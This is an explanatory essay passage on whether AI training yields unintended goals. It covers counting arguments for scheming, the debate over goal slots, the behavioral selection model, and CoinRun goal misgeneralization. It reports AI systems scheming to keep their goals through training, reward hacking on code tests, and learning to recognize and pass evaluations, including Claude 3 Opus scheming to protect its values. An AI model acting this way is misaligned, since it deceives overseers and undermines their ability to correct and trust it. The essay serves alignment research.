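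Hubinger and colleagues also describe several cleaning robots that would do well in training. One wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, so it might scatter the dust again if it could. Another wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it might empty a potted plant to vacuum up the soil. A third wants as little stuff as possible to exist. It cleans only because it mistakenly believes that this destroys the dirt, so its behavior would get worse as its understanding of the world improved.

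This shows only that training permits such objectives. Hubinger and colleagues think training might also favor them, for much the same reason Wei Dai gave for small circuits. A network that pursues a good proxy, a stand-in that usually goes along with the base objective, can use its computation to plan instead of working out what to plan for.

### Counting the goals that fit

The red-seeker does well in training because red things and doors coincide there. A more capable AI might do well without such a coincidence. For example, an AI that wants to maximize the number of paperclips over the next century, and understands that it is in training, may do whatever earns reward so that developers deploy it with its goal intact and it can make paperclips later. The same plan would serve almost any long-term goal, so an enormous number of objectives fit the training data.

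In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. In Carlsmith's strict counting argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals. More schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, and other things equal, training should produce a schemer. In this argument, training is a search that picks almost at random among the goals that score well.

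Carlsmith prefers a hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this isn't a very principled argument. After considering many other points on both sides, he put the chance of scheming at about 25%. That estimate is for a goal-directed model that is aware of its situation and somewhat better than people at most things, and that developers trained by ordinary methods on long real-world tasks.

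Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They reject both versions of the counting argument because both rely on the principle of indifference, as does the parody about overfitting. That principle could give any event a probability of 50% by treating its happening and not happening as equally likely.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same objection using Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we draw it. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from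 the whole disk. "A random chord" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how to draw it, and the essay argues that the same is true of "a random goal".

One reader replied that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the space of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of dividing it, so we don't need to know which way is right. The essay's author answered that this is another counting argument, about ways of dividing the space. The author also pointed out that evolution produces intelligent animals with legs quite easily, even though only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that it deserves less weight the further it is from how developers train AI systems.

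Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope with an analogy. Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think he probably ate Chinese food (the chance is about 91% if every restaurant is equally likely). Suppose we then learn that he played golf last week, even though the town has 1,000 movie theaters and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he saw a movie, but that mistake is little evidence about where he ate.

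Similarly, the fact that networks don't usually overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. This is a good answer to the claim that counting provides no evidence at all. But it makes the counting argument a default that we should abandon once we know something about Bob's tastes, and researchers already know something about the biases of training.

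### Is the goal a separate part?

To count goals, we have to assume that a network could have had a different goal and otherwise worked in much the same way. *Scheming AIs* notes that some discussions treat a model as a "goal-achieving engine" with a separate "goal slot", whose contents can change without affecting the engine. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it. They think that a network learns many context-specific rules of thumb, and that a goal is just a convenient description of the resulting behavior. If they are right, counting possible goals gives us no evidence about which behavior training will produce.

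Their practical reason for doubting that networks have goal slots is that flexibility is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully flexible system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it is useful for another, and that it can't take shortcuts that only work for one goal. Vendrov's objection to inner search is much the same.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective might not govern behavior even if a network had one. They imagine a system that plans hospital operations. It uses a language model to generate N possible plans and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This is a search with an explicit objective, so it meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer. But the chosen plan depends heavily on which plans the language model generates.

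If N is 1,000 and the language model suggests blackmailing the hospital's managers once in a trillion tries, blackmail will be among the options in only one operation in a billion. With a much larger N, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to find blackmail, because nothing about training on past medical plans would lead the classifier to score blackmail especially well.

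The hospital example shows convincingly that a search with an explicit objective need not pursue that objective competently in the real world. Leela is a real system with a similar limitation, since it doesn't always choose the move it rates highest. But the example relies on a classifier that scores plans by superficial features. If the classifier could accurately predict each plan's consequences, blackmail might score very well, and a search with a large enough N would find it. The hospital also didn't want constant cleaning. The example is therefore better evidence against scheming than against premise 5.

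Belrose and Pope compare the belief in precise inner goals with an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at a fly could be trying to catch flies or small black dots. Both aims would have fed its ancestors equally well, so natural selection can't have favored one over the other. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think that there is no fact about which of the two the frog is aiming at, and that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

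That is reasonable as long as those situations resemble training. The red-seeker and the door-seeker behave differently in a maze with a blue door, and we can see the difference without settling what either is really aiming at. How much this matters depends on how often people will use AI systems in circumstances unlike their training.

Carlsmith also objected that explicit goals explain some human behavior. People book a flight to New York because they want to be there and know that the flight will take them. John Wentworth added that organisms ended up highly modular even though evolution shaped them as wholes, rather than assembling them from separately tested parts.

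### Deriving a goal slot from compression

Wentworth also thought a different counting argument basically works. It combines the parameter-volume explanation of why networks generalize with his view that a general-purpose search is compact. Such a search has to accept many different problems, so it needs somewhere to store a description of the current one, and that place works like a goal slot. Training would then produce a replaceable goal for the same reason it produces networks that generalize.

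One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* couldn't see why a bias towards simplicity would lead to a random goal rather than the simplest one. Another answered that counting and simplicity are the same argument. They reasoned that an instruction that stops after "The goal is" is shorter than one that goes on to specify helpfulness, and that whatever happens to be in the remaining space becomes the goal.

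Suppose the slot has 30 bits and the intended goal needs particular values for all of them. If every setting of the slot leads to the same behavior in training, a random setting has about a one in a billion chance of giving the intended goal. But if the network already has a concept of helpfulness elsewhere, ten bits might be enough to refer to it. The other 20 bits could then take any value, and the chance would rise to one in 1,024. The chance therefore depends on how many bits the slot needs to refer to the intended goal, which nobody knows how to measure in a real network.

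The assumption that every setting leads to the same behavior is even more important. It might be true of an AI that understands its training and plans far ahead, but a simple game-playing agent with a random goal would play badly, and training would change it. The commenter who equated counting with simplicity accepted this limit and wasn't sure the picture fits today's most advanced language models either. Wentworth doubted, with low confidence, that current architectures favor general-purpose search.

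Carlsmith estimated how much simpler a schemer's goal could be in a model with a trillion weights. If the model used at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 complex concepts, a concept like honesty would take up at most about a million weights. A schemer with a one-weight goal could save nearly all of these, but they are only a millionth of the model. In any case, a capable schemer would need to understand honesty too, so the only saving is in what it takes to turn a concept into a goal. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a reference to any one of them needs no more than about 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model.

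Carlsmith concluded that the advantage is probably very small. That follows if simplicity matters because spare weights can be used to earn more reward, the explanation he finds most convincing. But if simplicity matters because simpler goals take up more of parameter space, the advantage could be large. Each bit saved would double the number of parameter settings that produce the goal, so saving 50 bits would make the schemer's goal about 10^15 times as likely as the alternative.

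However, a schemer also has to work out why earning reward serves its goal and when to stop cooperating. If the weights for this reasoning took 60 bits, the non-schemer would be about 1,000 times as likely as the schemer. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning is a bigger disadvantage than the simpler goal is an advantage, partly because the reasoning uses computation that could have improved performance. Developers could increase this disadvantage by giving the model less time or by making it reason in text that people can read.

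Carlsmith also noticed that the simplicity argument has a strange implication. If training selects hard for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. That goal might be to maximize the amount of hydrogen, even if training was entirely about collecting gold coins. He is skeptical of this. People who worry about scheming usually imagine an AI whose goal is obviously connected to its training, such as getting gold for all time.

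### Objectives that grow out of early training

We need the local reading to explain why the goal would involve gold. In the policy-gradient update, the reward R only scales the change to the weights. The network doesn't have to receive R as an input or represent it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued from this that we shouldn't assume a trained agent will care about reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions, and those computations may be about something other than reward.

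Turner's example is a robot that picks up trash. It might learn to reach out whenever it detects trash near the center of its view. Each reward strengthens this rule, which refers to trash and motor commands but not to reward. An agent could still come to pursue reward if thinking about reward helped it choose actions that earned more reward. But training can strengthen such thoughts only once they occur and affect the agent's actions.

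Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about the order in which parts of a network develop. An agent that pursues a proxy has to predict how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective itself, it may also have to predict how the proxy affects the base objective. That second ability helps little until the first one works, so gradient descent puts little pressure on the network to develop it early. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect mesa-optimizers to become good at pursuing proxies first and possibly become better aligned later. Unlike most of the arguments in their paper, this one depends on training being local.

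Two of the arguments in *Scheming AIs* also concern the path that training takes. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training, because pursuing that goal earns enough reward. Once it understands, it has a reason to perform well so that training won't change its goal. For example, a model that first learned to collect gold coins might end up scheming to get gold for all time.

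Until the model understands its situation, training penalizes the long-term goal whenever it reduces reward, and developers could deliberately set tasks where it does. Even after the model starts to scheme, its goal may drift. Gradient descent keeps changing the weights, and a schemer would behave the same way in training whatever its long-term goal, so training wouldn't correct the drift. Carlsmith credits this objection to Katja Grace.

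The other argument starts with a model that understands training but whose goal doesn't earn full reward. Gradient descent will keep changing the model, and may settle on the nearest goal that earns full reward. So many possible goals would lead a model to scheme that one of them might be the nearest. But the model already has concepts of reward and of what its developers asked for, so a goal based on either could be nearer.

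It also isn't clear that gradient descent can gradually turn a non-schemer into a schemer, because the barrier from the budget model applies here too. If a model cares only about the current hour, making it also care about the next hour earns no extra reward until it realizes that performing well now will help it later.

The local reading therefore also implies unintended objectives, but different ones. On the search reading, we should expect the simplest objective that fits all the training data, even if training never made it salient. On the local reading, the order of training also matters, and we should expect an objective related to what earned reward early on, even if a simpler one was available.

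To see how much the order could matter, take the red-door agent and suppose that a fraction f of its mazes has a blue door and a red object elsewhere. Let q be the chance that it goes to the door in one of these mazes. If a single adjustable number determines q, the simple policy-gradient rule with very small steps makes q grow at the rate

f q²(1 − q)²

times the learning rate. An agent that starts with no preference, at q = 0.5, reaches 90% after about 13/f units of training. An agent that has already learned to choose red 99.9% of the time needs about 1,026/f units, or 77 times as long. The mazes are the same in both cases, and so is the objective that earns the most reward. But developers who added the blue doors late, and stopped training at the usual time, would probably end up with a red-seeker.

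### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to combine the two approaches. They describe a model's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions, such as Turner's rule for grabbing trash. A pattern is selected when it gains influence, which in reinforcement learning happens when it leads to actions that earn reward. They therefore expect the patterns in a trained model to be the ones that cause their own reinforcement.

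They call a pattern a motivation if it favors actions that the model believes will lead to a particular result. A motivation can be as modest as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one. The definition describes behavior rather than how the network works inside, so it covers systems that perform no inner search.

Suppose that a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from another model that judges its work. Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum:

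- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. The authors include it in a broader group of fitness-seekers, which want to gain influence or want something that directly leads to it.
- A schemer wants something that influence will later make possible, such as long-term power.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing the tests and pleasing the judge, in just the right proportions.

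If the reward is flawed, the motivation that developers intended is not on this list. Suppose only incorrect code can pass one of the tests. An agent that follows its instructions will fail that test and get less reward than an agent that does whatever it takes to pass. Developers can fix the test, or they can change the instructions to permit what the test rewards. The second approach, called inoculation prompting, is meant to preserve a habit of following instructions through training.

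When several motivations earn reward equally well, other factors determine which one the model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris group these factors together as an implicit prior. The number of possible goals favors schemers, because so many long-term goals lead to scheming. Pressure for speed favors kludges and reward-seekers, which don't have to work out how reward serves some further goal. A schemer that never has a reason to do anything except earn reward might also gradually lose its unused goal and become a reward-seeker. Pretraining favors whatever the model could already imitate.

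The prior also matters when motivations are not equally fit, because training stops before selection finishes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that following instructions starts with 1,000 times as much influence as seeking reward, but that flawed tests make reward-seeking's relative influence grow by 1% per round of training. The two would have equal influence after about 694 rounds. If training stopped after 300, following instructions would still have about 50 times as much influence. For this reason, Mallen and Shlegeris expect that even dangerously capable AI systems won't behave in ways that maximize reward.

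This is as-if selection applied to the parts of one network, like the competition between circuits. Reinforcement happens one update at a time, but the prediction comes from comparing how well each pattern would do at the end of training. The paper acknowledges that this won't work if training is strongly path dependent. An agent that tries to cheat a few times early in training, is caught and loses reward may never try again, even though a subtler form of cheating would have been rewarded. To predict this, we would have to know what the agent tried and when.

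The model has two other important gaps. First, it leaves out the testing that developers do before releasing a system. They may retrain the system if they dislike the results, so earning reward isn't the only way for a pattern to survive. This works against obvious reward-seekers but could favor schemers that are good at passing tests. Second, a reader objected that the model leaves out reflection, the possibility that a capable system might think about its own motivations and change them. Mallen later agreed that this omission was important and said reflection might even turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations.

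Mallen also clarified that the model is meant to predict what a system will do after training. All three kinds of motivation can produce the same behavior during training, so seeing a system cheat on its tests doesn't establish why it cheats. A reward-seeker might find new ways to get reward as it becomes more capable, whereas a kludge that cheats out of habit probably wouldn't.

### What trained agents have come to pursue

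The best-known experiment on learned goals closely resembles the red-door example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to go right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still played skillfully, but they kept going right instead of heading for the coin.

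Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random positions in a couple of percent of the training levels, which was enough to fix the problem. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay used this result against the counting argument. An astronomical number of strange objectives would also fit the varied levels, but the agents learned to seek the coin. The commenter thinks the agents didn't learn the strange objectives because those are more complicated.

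The original agents show that training can produce a competent agent with the wrong aim when two aims coincide. The second experiment shows that the wrong aim need not survive even a slight difference in reward. If 2% of the levels have the coin elsewhere, an agent that always goes right loses at most 2% of its reward, but that loss was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

The experiment doesn't distinguish well between the two readings of training. On the search reading, going right is a simpler objective than finding a coin, and the varied levels stop it from being one of the highest-scoring objectives. On the local reading, going right earned reward early in training because it didn't require recognizing the coin, and the varied levels then pushed the agents away from it. A better test would introduce the same varied levels to some agents at the beginning of training and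 to others near the end. If both groups ended up the same, this would favor the search reading or as-if selection, while a lasting difference would favor the local reading.

CoinRun also provides little evidence about mesa-objectives. The experiment shows that learned behavior can have an unintended direction. But an agent could go right by following a simple rule, without comparing any plans, so the result doesn't show that a learned search can have an unintended objective. The agents couldn't have schemed either, because they didn't understand their training.

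Language models do have some understanding of it, which makes many more outcomes possible. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that Anthropic researchers studied, which behaved well in chat but reward hacked when it wrote code, pursuing high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. This looks more like a kludge than a single objective that governs everything the model does. We would also expect this on the local reading, in which training strengthens different patterns in different contexts.

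They give Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, as an example of scheming that depends on context. It schemes to protect values related to animal welfare in some situations and values related to avoiding harm in others, but it rarely schemes in general. The model may care about both values all the time and reveal each only when it is relevant. Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with a random draw from all possible long-term goals, because people often express both values in writing, unlike a goal such as maximizing hydrogen.

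Mallen and Shlegeris also think many current models finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of reward hacking that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. The models stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. This supports the local reading, or at least a strong prior, but the pattern may change as developers use more reinforcement learning.

An "honest test" might distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, which behavior on ordinary tasks can't do. Developers would credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless, planning to try to remove the tendency afterwards if the model accepted. A pure reward-seeker should accept, but both a schemer that wants to be deployed and a model with the intended motivation should refuse. A refusal therefore wouldn't settle the most important question, which is whether the model is a schemer.

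Developers who keep retraining a model until it passes their tests may also teach it to recognize tests and behave well in them, which Mallen and Shlegeris believe happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Premise 5 applies to these tests too, because developers who select models by their test behavior can't distinguish between motivations that lead to the same answers. That would require examining the computation that produced the answers, as researchers have begun to do with models that play Sokoban and chess.
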